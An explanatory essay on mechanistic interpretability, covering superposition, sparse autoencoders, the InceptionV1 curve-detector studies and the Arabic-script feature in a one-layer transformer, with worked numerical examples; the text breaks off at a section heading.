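# Decoding the features of neural networks one at a time: how it is done and why it is hard

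## What a feature is and how researchers read one

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the numbers that govern those steps. It adjusts them, often billions of them, until the outputs fit a large body of examples. The resulting program works, but the people who trained it cannot fully explain how. Interpretability is the field that tries to explain it. In one branch, mechanistic interpretability, researchers study the internal computation to learn what the individual parts respond to and what they contribute to the result.

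Researchers were studying individual neurons before today's large language models existed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes work from 2015 and 2016 in which researchers examined the neurons of earlier text networks by hand and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) turned this practice into a research programme, proposing that single neurons, and even single weights, were worth serious investigation, much as cells were to early microscopists.

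Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, points out in *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* that researchers can record every neuron in a network at once, silence or stimulate any of them, and test any input. Neuroscientists cannot do all of this with a brain. Even with this access, researchers find the recordings hard to interpret.

### Neurons, layers and activations

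A network's neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer works on the output of the one before. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a simple function to the total. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. For example, a ReLU neuron with weights 2 and −1 and a bias of −0.5 turns the inputs 1 and 0.3 into 2 − 0.3 − 0.5 = 1.2. If the inputs are 0.3 and 1, the total is −0.9, so the neuron outputs 0. The output is called the neuron's activation on that input, and the neuron "fires" when its activation is well away from zero.

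A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each point gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Each neuron has a separate activation on every token, so a researcher can shade a page of text according to how strongly one neuron fired on each word. Most current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token, the residual stream, and every layer reads from this list and adds something back to it. Within a layer, the attention part moves information between tokens. The other part, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on each token separately and holds the neurons. In its standard form, an MLP that receives the list h adds this to the stream:

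W_2 ReLU(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2

Each row of W_1 determines what one neuron responds to, and the matching column of W_2 determines what that neuron adds to the layer's output when it fires. One can therefore study a neuron through its input weights or its output weights.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as the presence of a curve or the fact that a text is in French. A single neuron may represent it, but more generally a direction does, meaning a fixed combination of neurons. The feature's strength on a given input is how far the layer's activations point in that direction. Researchers have never agreed on an exact definition of a feature. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions and settled only loosely on one. Barez and colleagues say that a feature's activation should predict the presence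 of a concept, and that changing the activation should change the network's behaviour related to that concept.

### Why one neuron may not equal one concept

A neuron would be easy to interpret if it fired on the word "blue", stayed near zero on everything else, and pushed the output towards blue things when someone turned it up. Some neurons come close, but many do not. In InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, Olah and colleagues describe a neuron that fires on cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. To check whether cats and cars share some subtle look, they generated images that excite the neuron as much as possible. The images showed whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with nothing in common. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests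 (the messages a browser sends to a website) and Korean text. Researchers call neurons that respond to several unrelated things polysemantic.

Polysemantic neurons are hard to label, and they also make the weights between neurons hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the one weight between them stands for 25 connections, and Olah and colleagues note that nobody can consider those connections individually.

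The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. Olah and colleagues thought they could see this in InceptionV1. One layer has a neuron that detects cars from wheels below and windows above. The next layer has no such neuron and spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. Superposition is possible because a space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at exact right angles, but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. The overlap causes interference, in which one feature fires and its neighbours seem to fire a little too.

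Sharing causes little error when features are sparse, meaning that each is rarely present. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the smallest example, in which two features share a single number h. Each feature is either present (1) or absent (0), and each is present on a fraction p of inputs, independently of the other. The network stores h = f_1 − f_2 and reads the features back as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h), so a positive h means feature 1 and a negative h means feature 2. This fails only when both are present, because then h = 0 and both look absent. If p is 1%, that happens on one input in 10,000, whereas a network that reserved h for feature 1 would miss feature 2 on one input in 100. The expected squared error is 2p² = 0.0002 with sharing and p = 0.01 without it, which is fifty times larger. Sharing gives the lower error until the features are present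 half the time. This low error depends heavily on ReLU setting negative values to zero, because a purely linear reading of h can never account for more than half the variance of either feature, however rare they are.

Elhage and colleagues got the same result from training, without designing the code by hand. They trained small networks to pass five features through two dimensions. When the features were often present, the networks represented the two most important ones and dropped the other three. With sparser features, the networks began to store extra ones in overlapping directions. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) summarizes the view that a real network has far more features than neurons, but that the number of features active on any one input is far smaller than the number of neurons. For large language models this is still a hypothesis, and neurons can be polysemantic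 for other reasons.

### The sparse autoencoder

If features lie in overlapping directions, researchers need a way to find the directions. The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. Let x be the list of activations at one place in the model on one token. Then

f = ReLU(W_e x + b_e)

x′ = W_d f + b_d

loss = ‖x − x′‖² + λ(f_1 + f_2 + … + f_n)

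The top line is the encoder, which turns x into a longer list f, with one entry for each learned feature in the SAE's dictionary. Each row of W_e detects one feature, and the corresponding entry of b_e sets how strong the match must be for that feature to activate. The middle line is the decoder. Each column of W_d is the direction of one learned feature, and the decoder rebuilds the activations by adding up the directions of the active features, each scaled by its strength, plus a fixed offset b_d. Training minimizes the loss, averaged over many tokens. The squared-error part of the loss measures how badly x′ matches x, and the second part is a sparsity penalty that adds λ for every unit of feature activation, where λ is a number the researcher chooses.

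An arrangement that Shi and colleagues use, with three features in two dimensions, shows why the penalty is needed. The three directions are 120 degrees apart, with the first along (1, 0), and the encoder measures how far x points along each of them. If only feature 1 is present, at strength 2, then x = (2, 0). The encoder's raw readings are 2, −1 and −1. ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, which gives f = (2, 0, 0), and the decoder returns (2, 0) exactly. But f = (3, 1, 1) rebuilds x just as well, because the three directions cancel when added in equal parts. Both lists have the same squared error, but the penalty is 2λ for the first and 5λ for the second, so it favors the sparse one. However, if all three features are present equally, x is (0, 0), the same as if none were present, and no decoder can distinguish the two cases.

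The penalty adds up the strengths instead of counting the active features because a small change in f almost never changes how many entries are above zero, so a count would give training no useful gradient. Barez and colleagues describe the side effects of using the sum. Training could shrink the penalty by making every strength tiny and every direction long, so designers usually fix each direction at length one. The penalty also lowers the strengths of features that are plainly present. Newer designs avoid this, for instance by keeping the k largest entries of f and setting the rest to zero.

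More powerful methods for finding sparse codes exist, but Bricken and colleagues preferred the SAE, partly because it handles very large datasets and partly because a stronger method might recover features that the model itself cannot use. The SAE's encoder applies one linear map and sets negative values to zero, which gives it roughly the power of a layer in the model. Training produces a set of numbered directions without names.

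### From a unit to a label

Researchers use much the same routine to work out what a neuron or a learned feature does, so "unit" here means either. *ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) divides the work on learned features into identification, interpretation and validation. In more detail, an investigation usually goes roughly as follows.

1. Choose a unit. It may belong to a family that looks promising, come from a random draw, or simply be the one that fires hardest on a text of interest.
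2. Collect its top examples: run a large dataset through the network and keep the inputs on which the unit fires most strongly. With an image model one can also generate a picture from scratch that makes the unit fire, a technique called feature visualization.
3. Guess a label from what the top examples have in common. A person can do this, or a language model.
4. Look at weaker activations, by sampling inputs from the whole range of strengths. A unit that fires on nothing but Arabic at the top may fire on Hebrew or stray symbols halfway down.
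5. Write inputs that should fire the unit and near misses that should not. For "Arabic script" one might try an Arabic poem and a recipe in Farsi, then the same poem in Latin letters and an English paragraph about Cairo. The near misses show whether the unit tracks the script, the language or the subject.
6. Ablate the unit or steer with it, and see what happens to the output.
7. Follow its connections to the earlier units that feed it and the later units that use it, or look at its near neighbours, whose directions almost coincide with its own. Either way leads to the next unit. A set of connected units that compute something together is a circuit.

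Li and colleagues complain that reading hundreds of examples for a feature by hand takes hours, and a single dictionary can hold a million features.

Ablation and steering need a little more explanation. Ablating a neuron means overwriting its activation with zero, or with some neutral value such as its average. For learned feature number i, the researcher runs the model as far as the layer in question, reads off f_i from the encoder, and replaces x with

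x + (a − f_i) d_i

where d_i is the feature's direction and a is the strength the researcher wants. Then the rest of the model runs as usual. Setting a to zero ablates the feature. Setting it high steers the model: Hussein, Raval and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders*, illustrate this with a feature for cats, which they turn up to pull the model's response towards that subject. They put the whole edited reconstruction back into the model. Adding only the difference, as in the formula, has the advantage of leaving alone whatever part of x the SAE failed to capture.

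These tests are especially informative for learned features, because SAE training uses only the activations at one place in the model and never the model's output. If ablating an "Arabic" feature makes the model worse at predicting Arabic, that is new evidence, as Bricken and colleagues argue, that the model uses the feature and that it is more than a pattern in the data. But neither test is conclusive. Later layers sometimes compensate for an ablated unit (the "hydra effect"), so a small change after ablation does not prove that the model wasn't using the unit. Steering often sets a unit to strengths that it seldom or never reaches on ordinary text, and at those strengths the model's behaviour may have little to do with what the unit normally does.

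### Specificity and sensitivity

Suppose a feature's top examples are all in Arabic, and a researcher labels it "Arabic script". Two numbers test how well the label fits. Specificity is how often the labelled concept is present when the feature fires. Sensitivity is how often the feature fires when the concept is present. Say the researcher runs a text of 100,000 tokens through the model and gets these counts:

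| | Feature fires | Feature silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic tokens | 90 | 210 | 300 |
| Other tokens | 10 | 99,690 | 99,700 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Specificity is 90/100 = 0.9 and sensitivity is 90/300 = 0.3. Since only 0.3% of the tokens are Arabic, a specificity of 0.9 is a strong result: the feature is clearly about something Arabic. It also misses 210 of the 300 Arabic tokens. (Machine-learning textbooks call these two quantities precision and recall. In medicine "specificity" means something else, the share of negative cases correctly left alone, which here would be 99,690 out of 99,700, or 99.99%. Almost any feature that rarely fires would score that well.)

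A researcher who read only the top examples, say the strongest 20 of the 100 firings, would very likely see only Arabic, since stray firings tend to be weak. Reading the rest of the list would reveal the ten false alarms but not the 210 misses, because the list contains only tokens on which the feature fired. To find the misses, the researcher has to start from Arabic text and check what the feature does there.

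Low sensitivity can mean that the label is too broad and the feature responds only to, say, Arabic verbs. It can also mean that the feature fails to fire on some of the text it should fire on. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, separated the two by testing features without using labels. They took 15 passages on which a feature fired, had a language model write ten new ones like them, and counted how many of the new passages the feature fired on. They tested a dictionary of a million features for Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model from Google. Of 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 on an automated test of interpretability, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 on a fifth or fewer.

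The new passages that failed to activate a feature were apparently good imitations of its real examples. Human judges who did not know which was which rated 79% of them as indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% for genuine examples. So about 6% of the features that looked good on inspection had serious gaps. Larger dictionaries did worse on average, with sensitivity falling from 0.92–0.94 at 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 at a million. Tian and colleagues had to leave out features that fired too seldom to supply 15 examples, or that stopped firing when they shortened the passage. That removed 79% of the features they sampled from the largest dictionaries, and rare or long-range features could well behave differently from the ones that remained.

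### What a label can mean

Someone who labels a unit "Arabic script" may be making any of three claims. The weakest is that Arabic script makes the unit fire. Researchers can check this claim using top examples, weaker activations and test inputs, and can measure how well it holds using specificity and sensitivity.

A different claim is that the unit makes the model more likely to produce Arabic. Only ablation, steering or inspecting the unit's outgoing weights can support this claim, because what activates a unit can differ from what the unit does. For example, a unit might fire on an opening bracket and raise the probability of a closing bracket later on. The label "opening bracket" would be accurate for what activates the unit but a poor description of its effect. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a six-level scale. The weakest claim is that some decoder can extract the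 property from the activations. A claim near the top of the scale is that intervening on the feature changes the model's behaviour through the supposed pathway. A property can easily meet the first standard and fail the second, since a layer may contain information that no later layer uses.

The boldest claim about a unit is that it does nothing else. *Curve Detectors*, a study of neurons in InceptionV1, calls this "purity" and concludes only that any second function would have to be rare. Olah and colleagues are just as careful about the same neurons. A sample of firings can easily miss a rare second function. Suppose a researcher reads 300 firings drawn at random from across the range of strengths, and every one fits the label. If a second cause accounted for 1% of the unit's firings, the sample would miss it about one time in twenty. If it accounted for one firing in 10,000, the sample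 would miss it 97% of the time. Testing the unit's effect on the output is no easier, because an ablation shows what the unit does only on the inputs researchers tried.

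## Ten curve detectors in an image model

In March 2020 OpenAI's interpretability team, then led by Chris Olah, began publishing its neuron-by-neuron study of InceptionV1. The articles appeared in the online journal Distill, which pointed out that the network's roughly 10,000 neurons are a large number but few enough for a group of people to study. The team called the project Circuits, and the neurons it studied most closely were ten that respond to curves.

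InceptionV1 was trained to sort photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, into categories such as breeds of dog. Its training did not directly reward it for finding curves. It is a convolutional network, so it applies each neuron with the same weights at every position in the image, and each neuron has a separate activation for every patch. The ten curve neurons are in a layer called mixed3b, the last of the five layers that the team grouped as "early vision". Each one responds to lines and boundaries that curve with a radius of around 60 pixels and face a particular direction. Much of the detailed work concerned one of them, neuron 379 in the layer, or 3b:379.

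Researchers widely agreed that the first layer of an image network detects edges, but many doubted reports of neurons for ears, cars or faces, and suspected that such neurons really tracked some texture that tends to go with the object. The team picked curves because they are only a modest step beyond edges, so a sceptic might be persuaded. Curves also suited experiments, since anyone can draw one to order, and the neurons that detect them are close enough to the input for a researcher to trace every chain of connections back to the pixels. Finding curves in natural photographs had been a hard problem for conventional computer vision, so a working detector would still be an accomplishment. However, neurons chosen because they are easy to test may be a poor guide to the other 9,990 neurons.

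Saying that a neuron "detects curves" could mean several things. The team separated four claims, and no single experiment could test them all. The first is that curves themselves, rather than something that accompanies them, make the neuron fire. The second is that the neuron responds to curves of many sizes, colours and textures. The third is that it has no important second function. The fourth is that the ten neurons together cover every orientation.

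### What makes one neuron fire

The team began with feature visualization, which starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise a neuron's activation. Everything in the finished picture is there because it made the neuron fire more, so the picture can separate what activates the neuron from what merely coincides with its firing. A neuron that responded to clock faces would have produced dials and hands, and a polysemantic one, like the cat-and-car neuron, could have produced a mixture. The curve neurons produced curves every time, even when the researchers added a term to the optimization that rewarded differences between the pictures.

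The pictures also showed that the neurons respond more strongly when the colours on the two sides of the curve contrast, and when short lines stick out at right angles to it. The team named the second effect combing, but nobody established why it occurs. The short lines might be useful evidence of a curve, since wheels have spokes and clocks have marks around the rim, or combing might be a side effect of how the network builds its detectors.

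Feature visualization shows only what activates a neuron most strongly, and the neuron could behave quite differently at the strengths it reaches on real photographs. In a later talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah compared the pictures to well-chosen variable names in a program, saying that they suggest what a neuron does and provide some evidence for it but are not decisive.

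To see how 3b:379 behaves on ordinary images, the team ran it on ImageNet and recorded the total it computes before ReLU removes the negative values. This total shows how close the neuron came to firing as well as how strongly it fired. The average was about −200, and the neuron fired in 11% of cases. The team then drew random images from every level of this total. The highest totals came from curves much like the one in the feature visualization, and weak firings came from imperfect curves, which were too flat or slightly turned. Totals around zero came mostly from straight lines and images without arcs. The most negative totals came from curves that faced more than 45 degrees away from the preferred direction. These samples could have revealed a second meaning among the middling activations, but none appeared.

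Many of the strongest images were of clocks, however, which raised the possibility that 3b:379 was a clock detector after all. To rule this out, the team used attribution, which divides a neuron's activation among the inputs that produced it. Slightly simplified, the total that goes into ReLU is

z = b + Σ w_k(i, j) · a_k(i, j)

Here a_k(i, j) is the activation of neuron k in the previous layer at position (i, j) in a 5-by-5 grid, w_k(i, j) is the weight on that activation, and the sum runs over all the neurons and positions. Each term is the contribution of one earlier neuron at one position. The researchers ran feature visualization on the whole set of terms to draw what had raised or lowered the total on a given photograph. The drawings traced the curves in the photograph.

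Nick Cammarata, a member of the team, also sorted more than 800 images by hand, with equal numbers from each band of activation strength. Without seeing the activations, he classified each image as a curve, an imperfect curve, unrelated, or a curve facing the wrong way. The groups separated cleanly by activation strength, and strong activations belonged almost entirely to curves. If the groups had been spread evenly across the bands, the label would have failed the test.

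The results were less clear for weaker activations, where Cammarata had labeled many of the images that fired the neuron "unrelated." When the team ran attribution on these images, it found faint curves in many of them that he had missed. He had been looking at curves for so long that he had begun to see afterimages and could no longer tell a subtle curve from an illusion. The team concluded that in these cases the neuron was better than he was at detecting curves. That may well be right, but the argument is somewhat circular. Attribution builds its pictures from the neurons one layer down, many of which detect lines and small curves themselves, so a chance arrangement of fragments might also look like a curve.

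The weak activations matter because there are so many of them. The number of activations falls exponentially with strength, so on a plain chart of how often each strength occurs, those in the range where 3b:379 is most reliable are too few to see. The team therefore weighted each activation by its strength, reasoning that stronger activations have more influence on later layers. For example, if 90 of 100 activations have strength 50 and the other ten have strength 500, the ten strong ones supply 5,000 of the 9,500 units of output, or 53%. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the output of 3b:379.

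The team attributed the remaining 45% to labelling mistakes and to noisy images that activated the neuron. It published no precision-recall curve because recall, the share of all curves on which the neuron fires strongly, would have depended mostly on the huge number of cases where the neuron fired weakly or not at all. Small labelling errors in those cases could have outweighed the rare clear curves. The hand labels therefore support the claim that strong firing indicates a curve, but give much weaker support to the claim that the neuron does nothing else.

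### Curves drawn to order

Photographs are not labelled with the radius and angle of each curve, so the researchers drew their own curves. They varied orientation and curvature step by step and recorded how neuron 3b:379 responded to every combination, a method they took from experiments on the visual cortex. The most effective drawing raised the neuron's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. If the neuron had been responding to some texture or object common in ImageNet, plain drawn curves should have barely activated it. It responded to a wide range of radii, and changing the colour of the curve or filling it in made little difference.

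The team also tested whether the neuron responds to any shape that points the right way, using angles, which are two straight lines meeting at a corner. The neuron responded somewhat whenever one of the lines lay along the tangent of its preferred curve, and most strongly when the whole angle came closest to that curve. The peak response grew with each step as the researchers gradually rounded off the corner. So straight edges and corners do excite the neuron, but in the way one would expect if they were partial matches to a curve, with a straight edge being a curve of infinite radius.

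The maps also broke up into thin wisps at their edges, where a change in orientation or curvature too small for a person to notice moved the activation by several standard deviations. The term "curve detector" accurately describes the average response, but it doesn't predict the response to every curve.

### One neuron leads to ten

Unlike the earlier tests, which could be run on a single neuron, rotation tests the whole family, which Olah and colleagues define as a set of features in one layer that detect small variations of the same thing. The team took photographs that activated one curve neuron, rotated them gradually, and recorded all ten neurons. Each neuron's response rose and fell smoothly around its preferred angle, and as one neuron's response faded, its neighbour began to fire. This would not have happened if the neurons had been responding to different things that happened to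 contain curves, such as plates for one and tyres for another.

The mathematical name for this property is equivariance. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, write the ten activations at one point as a list f(x) = (curve_1(x), …, curve_10(x)) and state the property as

f(g·x) = g·f(x)

On the left, g rotates the image around that point. On the right, it shifts the entries of the list by the corresponding number of places. If the neurons were evenly spaced, they would be 36 degrees apart, and rotating the image by 36 degrees would shift each activation to the next neuron. The real neurons follow this rule only approximately. The team's plot of responses by angle had two large gaps at the top and smaller ones at the bottom, where no curve neuron responded well. This was partly because mixed3b also has "double curve" neurons, which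 respond to curves in two different directions and fill some of the gaps.

Families are useful because someone who understands one member can make specific predictions about the others and knows what to look for when one seems to be missing. Families also recur across networks. Olah, Cammarata and their co-authors trained a separate network whose design forced half of the neurons to come in 16 rotated copies. It classified images very badly, but its rotated families also included curve detectors. The Circuits team saw similar neurons in the standard image models AlexNet, VGG19 and a residual network, though Olah and colleagues called their evidence that the same features form everywhere anecdotal.

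### Following the weights back and forward

The experiments so far measure only how the neuron responds to images. They could all miss a second function if no photograph or drawing happened to trigger it. Examining the weights is a separate check, because any second cause of firing has to act through them.

The strongest inputs to the curve neurons come from simpler curve and line detectors in the previous layer, mixed3a. A 5-by-5 grid of weights, the w_k(i, j) in the formula above, connects each early curve detector to each full curve detector. When the two neurons respond most strongly to the same orientation, the positive weights in the grid form a curve, with small negative weights or zeros around it. Short curves that line up along the path of a larger one therefore excite the full detector. When the two neurons respond most strongly to opposite orientations, the weights along the path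 are negative.

The small negative weights make the neuron respond to a curve that stands out from its surroundings and ignore a field of similar marks. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the grid has a weight of 1 on five squares that form an arc and −0.25 on the other twenty. If the early detector fires with strength 1 on the arc alone, it contributes 5 to the neuron's input. If it fires with strength 1 on all 25 squares, as it might on a repeating texture, it contributes 5 − 5 = 0.

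Each early detector in mixed3a also fires weakly for curves turned by 180 degrees, a response the team calls an echo. The neurons in mixed3b have no echoes, probably because opposite-facing detectors inhibit them. From one neuron in the family to the next, the grids rotate along with the preferred orientation.

Olah and colleagues saw nothing in the weights that suggested a second cause of firing. However, they could not explain the role of many smaller weights, and the grids they read are simplified, because each grid multiplies together two successive steps of the network and leaves out a ReLU between them. A rare second function could still arise from many small weights acting together.

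The connections lead back to the pixels in a few more steps. The first layer consists mostly of colour-contrast detectors and Gabor filters, which respond to an edge at a given angle and position. The second combines Gabor filters into edge detectors that tolerate small shifts and respond whichever side is darker. In the third, about a quarter of the neurons respond to single longer lines, and the first tiny curve detectors appear. Mixed3a combines these into the early curves.

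In the forward direction, the team looked at client neurons, the later neurons that rely on a given one. The curve neurons' clients were detectors for circles, spirals, three-dimensional curvature and "evolutes", arrangements of curves that face away from a common centre. If the main clients had been fur detectors, for example, the label "curve detector" would have been incomplete at best. Small-curve detectors feed small-circle detectors in the earlier layers, and large-curve detectors feed large-circle detectors in later layers, through the same pattern of weights.

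In the next layer, mixed4a, the labels become a matter of judgement. One neuron there looks like an upward-facing curve detector with puzzling extra responses at two other angles. Its dataset examples show the rims of cups and pans seen from an angle, and the team decided it was better to call it a detector for tilted circles.

### A replacement written by hand

If the researchers understood how the network detects curves, they should have been able to build a curve detector themselves. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues did so in *Curve Circuits* (2021), where one of the team set the weights without copying them from InceptionV1. *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, a set of slides by Olah (2020), says that a small Python program filled in the weights for hundreds of neurons over five layers. In the design, which follows the account above, Gabor filters feed detectors for rough lines, which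 feed detectors for lines and early curves, which feed detectors for full curves. At each stage the positive weights lie along the tangent of the shape, and every family of neurons consists of rotated copies of one pattern.

The result has about 50,000 weights. A person can manage that many only because the symmetry cuts the amount to understand by a factor of about fifty.

This test was the most likely to expose a mistaken reading of the weights, which can sound plausible in prose but will not produce a working network. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues report that, on drawn curves, the artificial neurons approximate the natural ones across a range of radii and orientations. Unlike the originals, the hand-written neurons are not robust to changes in colour and texture, so the copy lacks whatever provides that tolerance in InceptionV1. The exercise shows that the described algorithm is enough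 to detect clean curves, but not that it accounts for everything the original neurons do.

### The missing curve detectors

In slides from 2020, Olah listed an open question about features that researchers might never see because each is only a small part of many neurons. At the time there was no good way to look for them. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) used sparse autoencoders to study the same network. Gorton trained one on each of the first five layers, each with 5 billion activations from ImageNet images. For mixed3b, the autoencoder covered the part of the layer where curve neurons are concentrated, and its dictionary had eight times as many entries as there were neurons in that part.

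Gorton then repeated the Circuits team's drawn-curve experiment on the learned features. Some closely matched the known curve neurons, while others responded to curves at angles the ten neurons did not cover. InceptionV1 represented those orientations in directions spread over several neurons, so examining the neurons one by one could not have found them.

A double-curve neuron, which the original team had suspected was polysemantic, split mainly into three learned features: one for each of its two curves, and a third that still responded to both. Gorton thought the third might be a failure of the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with higher sparsity penalties. As the penalty rose, the third feature's maximum activation fell and the two single-curve features grew stronger. This fits Gorton's explanation, but it also means that the features an autoencoder finds depend partly on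 the sparsity penalty the researcher chooses.

The 2020 list of curve detectors was incomplete. This does not affect the evidence about the ten neurons, since 3b:379 responds to curves whether or not there are others like it. But the claim that the family covers all orientations needs correcting, because the neurons alone left gaps that the network fills by other means. The circuit diagrams also need correcting, because they show any connection through a spread-out curve feature as scattered small weights between unrelated neurons. Some of the weights that Olah and colleagues could not explain may belong to such connections, although Gorton did not trace them.

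Gorton calls the work a very early report and presents selected examples, not a systematic survey. The evidence covers what activates the new features, but not whether later layers use them in the same way as the curve neurons. There may also be more missing features that the work didn't find.

### The cost of ten neurons

Olah noticed in mid-2018 that the curve neurons formed a family, and built the first versions of several of the experiments. Cammarata took over most of the detailed investigation, and Gabriel Goh contributed techniques and the code for tracing curves. The two articles on the neurons have seven authors in total, and the second appeared in January 2021. The team expected to understand the family in a week but spent months on it. One paper grew into a plan for three, on the neurons' behaviour, their circuits and a comparison between models. The first is about 7,000 words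 long. The researchers had worried that ten neurons were too narrow a subject for a paper, but by the end of it they thought a complete account would take a book.

Ten neurons are a thousandth of InceptionV1, so at two months for every ten, studying the whole network would take more than 160 years. The team did not think every neuron needed this much study. They had understood the basics of the curve neurons at first glance, from feature visualizations and dataset examples that take seconds to call up. Most of the time therefore went into testing a label they already had and working out the mechanism behind it. This is reassuring about quick labels for neurons as clean as these, but it is little evidence about polysemantic ones.

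In a 2021 80,000 Hours interview, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah said the largest circuit anyone had carefully understood probably had 50,000 parameters, while the largest language models already had hundreds of billions. He was still optimistic, partly because symmetries like the one among the curve neurons can greatly reduce the work.

Olah estimated in slides from 2020 that the team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's 10,000 neurons "quite well", including about 80% of those in early vision. The early layers have 1,056 neurons, and researchers had spent only a few minutes on many of them.

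## Arabic, DNA and base64 features in a one-layer language model

Unlike the curve neurons, many neurons in language models have no obvious label to test, so Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, including Olah, looked for units that would be easier to interpret. In October 2023 they reported the results of training sparse autoencoders on a very small transformer, which they called the simplest language model "we profoundly don't understand".

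The model has one attention block and one MLP with 512 neurons. The team trained it on 100 billion tokens from the Pile, a public collection of web pages, books, code and scientific papers. They then recorded the neurons' activations on 8 billion tokens and used the recordings to train dictionaries of many sizes, from 512 learned features to 131,072 (256 per neuron). Most of the analysis uses a dictionary of 4,096 features. Of these, 168 never fired in a sample of 100 million examples, and another 292 fired on fewer than one in a million. The team set both groups aside, which left 3,636.

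Because the model had only one layer, a feature's effect on its output was much easier to measure. After the MLP, the model only rescales the residual stream and multiplies it by a fixed matrix. This gives each token in the vocabulary a score called a logit, which is higher for tokens that are more likely to come next. A feature's effect on the logits is therefore nearly proportional to its activation, and researchers can calculate it from the weights. In a deeper model, later layers would complicate the calculation.

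The team had first tried to train models whose neurons would each respond to one thing. They made the activations so sparse that neurons typically fired alone, which rules out superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic. A simple example shows why. Suppose text comes in four equally common contexts, A, B, C and D, each with its own next token, and the model has one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires only in context A, the model predicts perfectly there but has to split its probability evenly among three tokens elsewhere, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron fires in both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Training minimizes the loss, so it favours the neuron with two meanings.

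### Following the Arabic feature

Bricken and colleagues ran a full set of tests on four features, which respond to Arabic script, Hebrew script, DNA sequences and base64, a way of writing any data as a string of letters, digits and two symbols. The team chose these four because a computer can recognize each kind of text by its characters. Another feature responds to text about fantasy games, which a computer can't recognize this way.

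The Arabic feature is number 3450 in the dictionary and fires on Arabic, Farsi and Urdu, which share a script. To test it on millions of tokens, the researchers needed a numerical stand-in, or proxy, for "this text is in Arabic script". They used

score(s) = log( P(s | Arabic) / P(s) )

where s is a token together with some of the text before it. The score is positive if the string is more common in Arabic-script text than in the Pile as a whole. By Bayes' rule it equals log( P(Arabic | s) / P(Arabic) ), which is easier to compute. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, keeps Arabic letters in their own blocks. If a string consists entirely of characters from those blocks, P(Arabic | s) is 1, and otherwise the team set it to one in ten billion. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens, so with natural logarithms the two scores are about 6.6 and −16.4.

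The tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, complicates this by splitting many Arabic characters into two tokens, neither of which is a character by itself. For each fragment, the team sampled places where it occurs and counted how often it was part of Arabic text.

By this proxy, 81% of the tokens on which the feature fired were in Arabic script. The share was 98% where the activation was above 5, but only 25% where the feature was barely active. Even 25% is almost 200 times the share of Arabic in the training data, but Arabic script doesn't explain the other three quarters of the weakest activations.

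The lead author, Bricken (2025), gives three possible reasons in *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks*. The proxy makes mistakes, because Arabic text contains spaces, line breaks and punctuation from outside the Arabic blocks. The model may be uncertain, since it is weak and often has only half a character as evidence. Or the dictionary may be too small, so that features it has no room for show up as weak firings of the features it contains. The team did not determine how much each contributes. When they weighted firings by strength, as the Circuits team had done for neuron 3b:379, most of the feature's total activation came from Arabic text.

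Feature 3450 also misses some Arabic. In a set of random examples, it failed to fire on five occurrences of "al-", the Arabic for "the", and a different feature, 3134, fired on exactly those five. When the tokenizer splits a character, 3450 fires only on the last token, while feature 3399 fires on the first. Examining what one feature missed therefore led to two others, and several features together appear to represent Arabic script.

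The team reported a correlation of 0.74 between the feature's activation and a positive proxy score over 40 million tokens, which reflects both specificity and sensitivity. For a rare concept and a feature that is either on or off, the correlation is roughly the square root of the product of specificity and sensitivity. A correlation of 0.74 and a specificity of 0.81 would then imply a sensitivity of about 0.68. The real feature varies in strength, so this is only a rough estimate.

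### What the feature does to the output

The team next calculated the feature's effect on every token in the vocabulary. They multiplied its direction by the MLP's output weights and then by the matrix that produces the logits, with an approximation for the rescaling in between. For most tokens the result was near zero. A small, separate group had much higher values. These were Arabic characters and the fragments that help form them.

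This calculation could overstate the feature's importance, for instance if the feature fired only where other features had already made Arabic tokens very unlikely. So the team ablated the feature on real text. In one short Arabic passage, ablation lowered the probability of every token in Arabic script and raised the probability of the full stop. In the examples the team showed, the only tokens the feature made less likely were punctuation marks that other scripts also use. The effects were larger where the feature was more active.

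They also used the feature to steer the model. They gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10, separated by commas, and held the feature at the highest strength they had observed. The model continued in Arabic script. This test is crude, but its result agrees with the ablation.

### Looking for a neuron that does the same job

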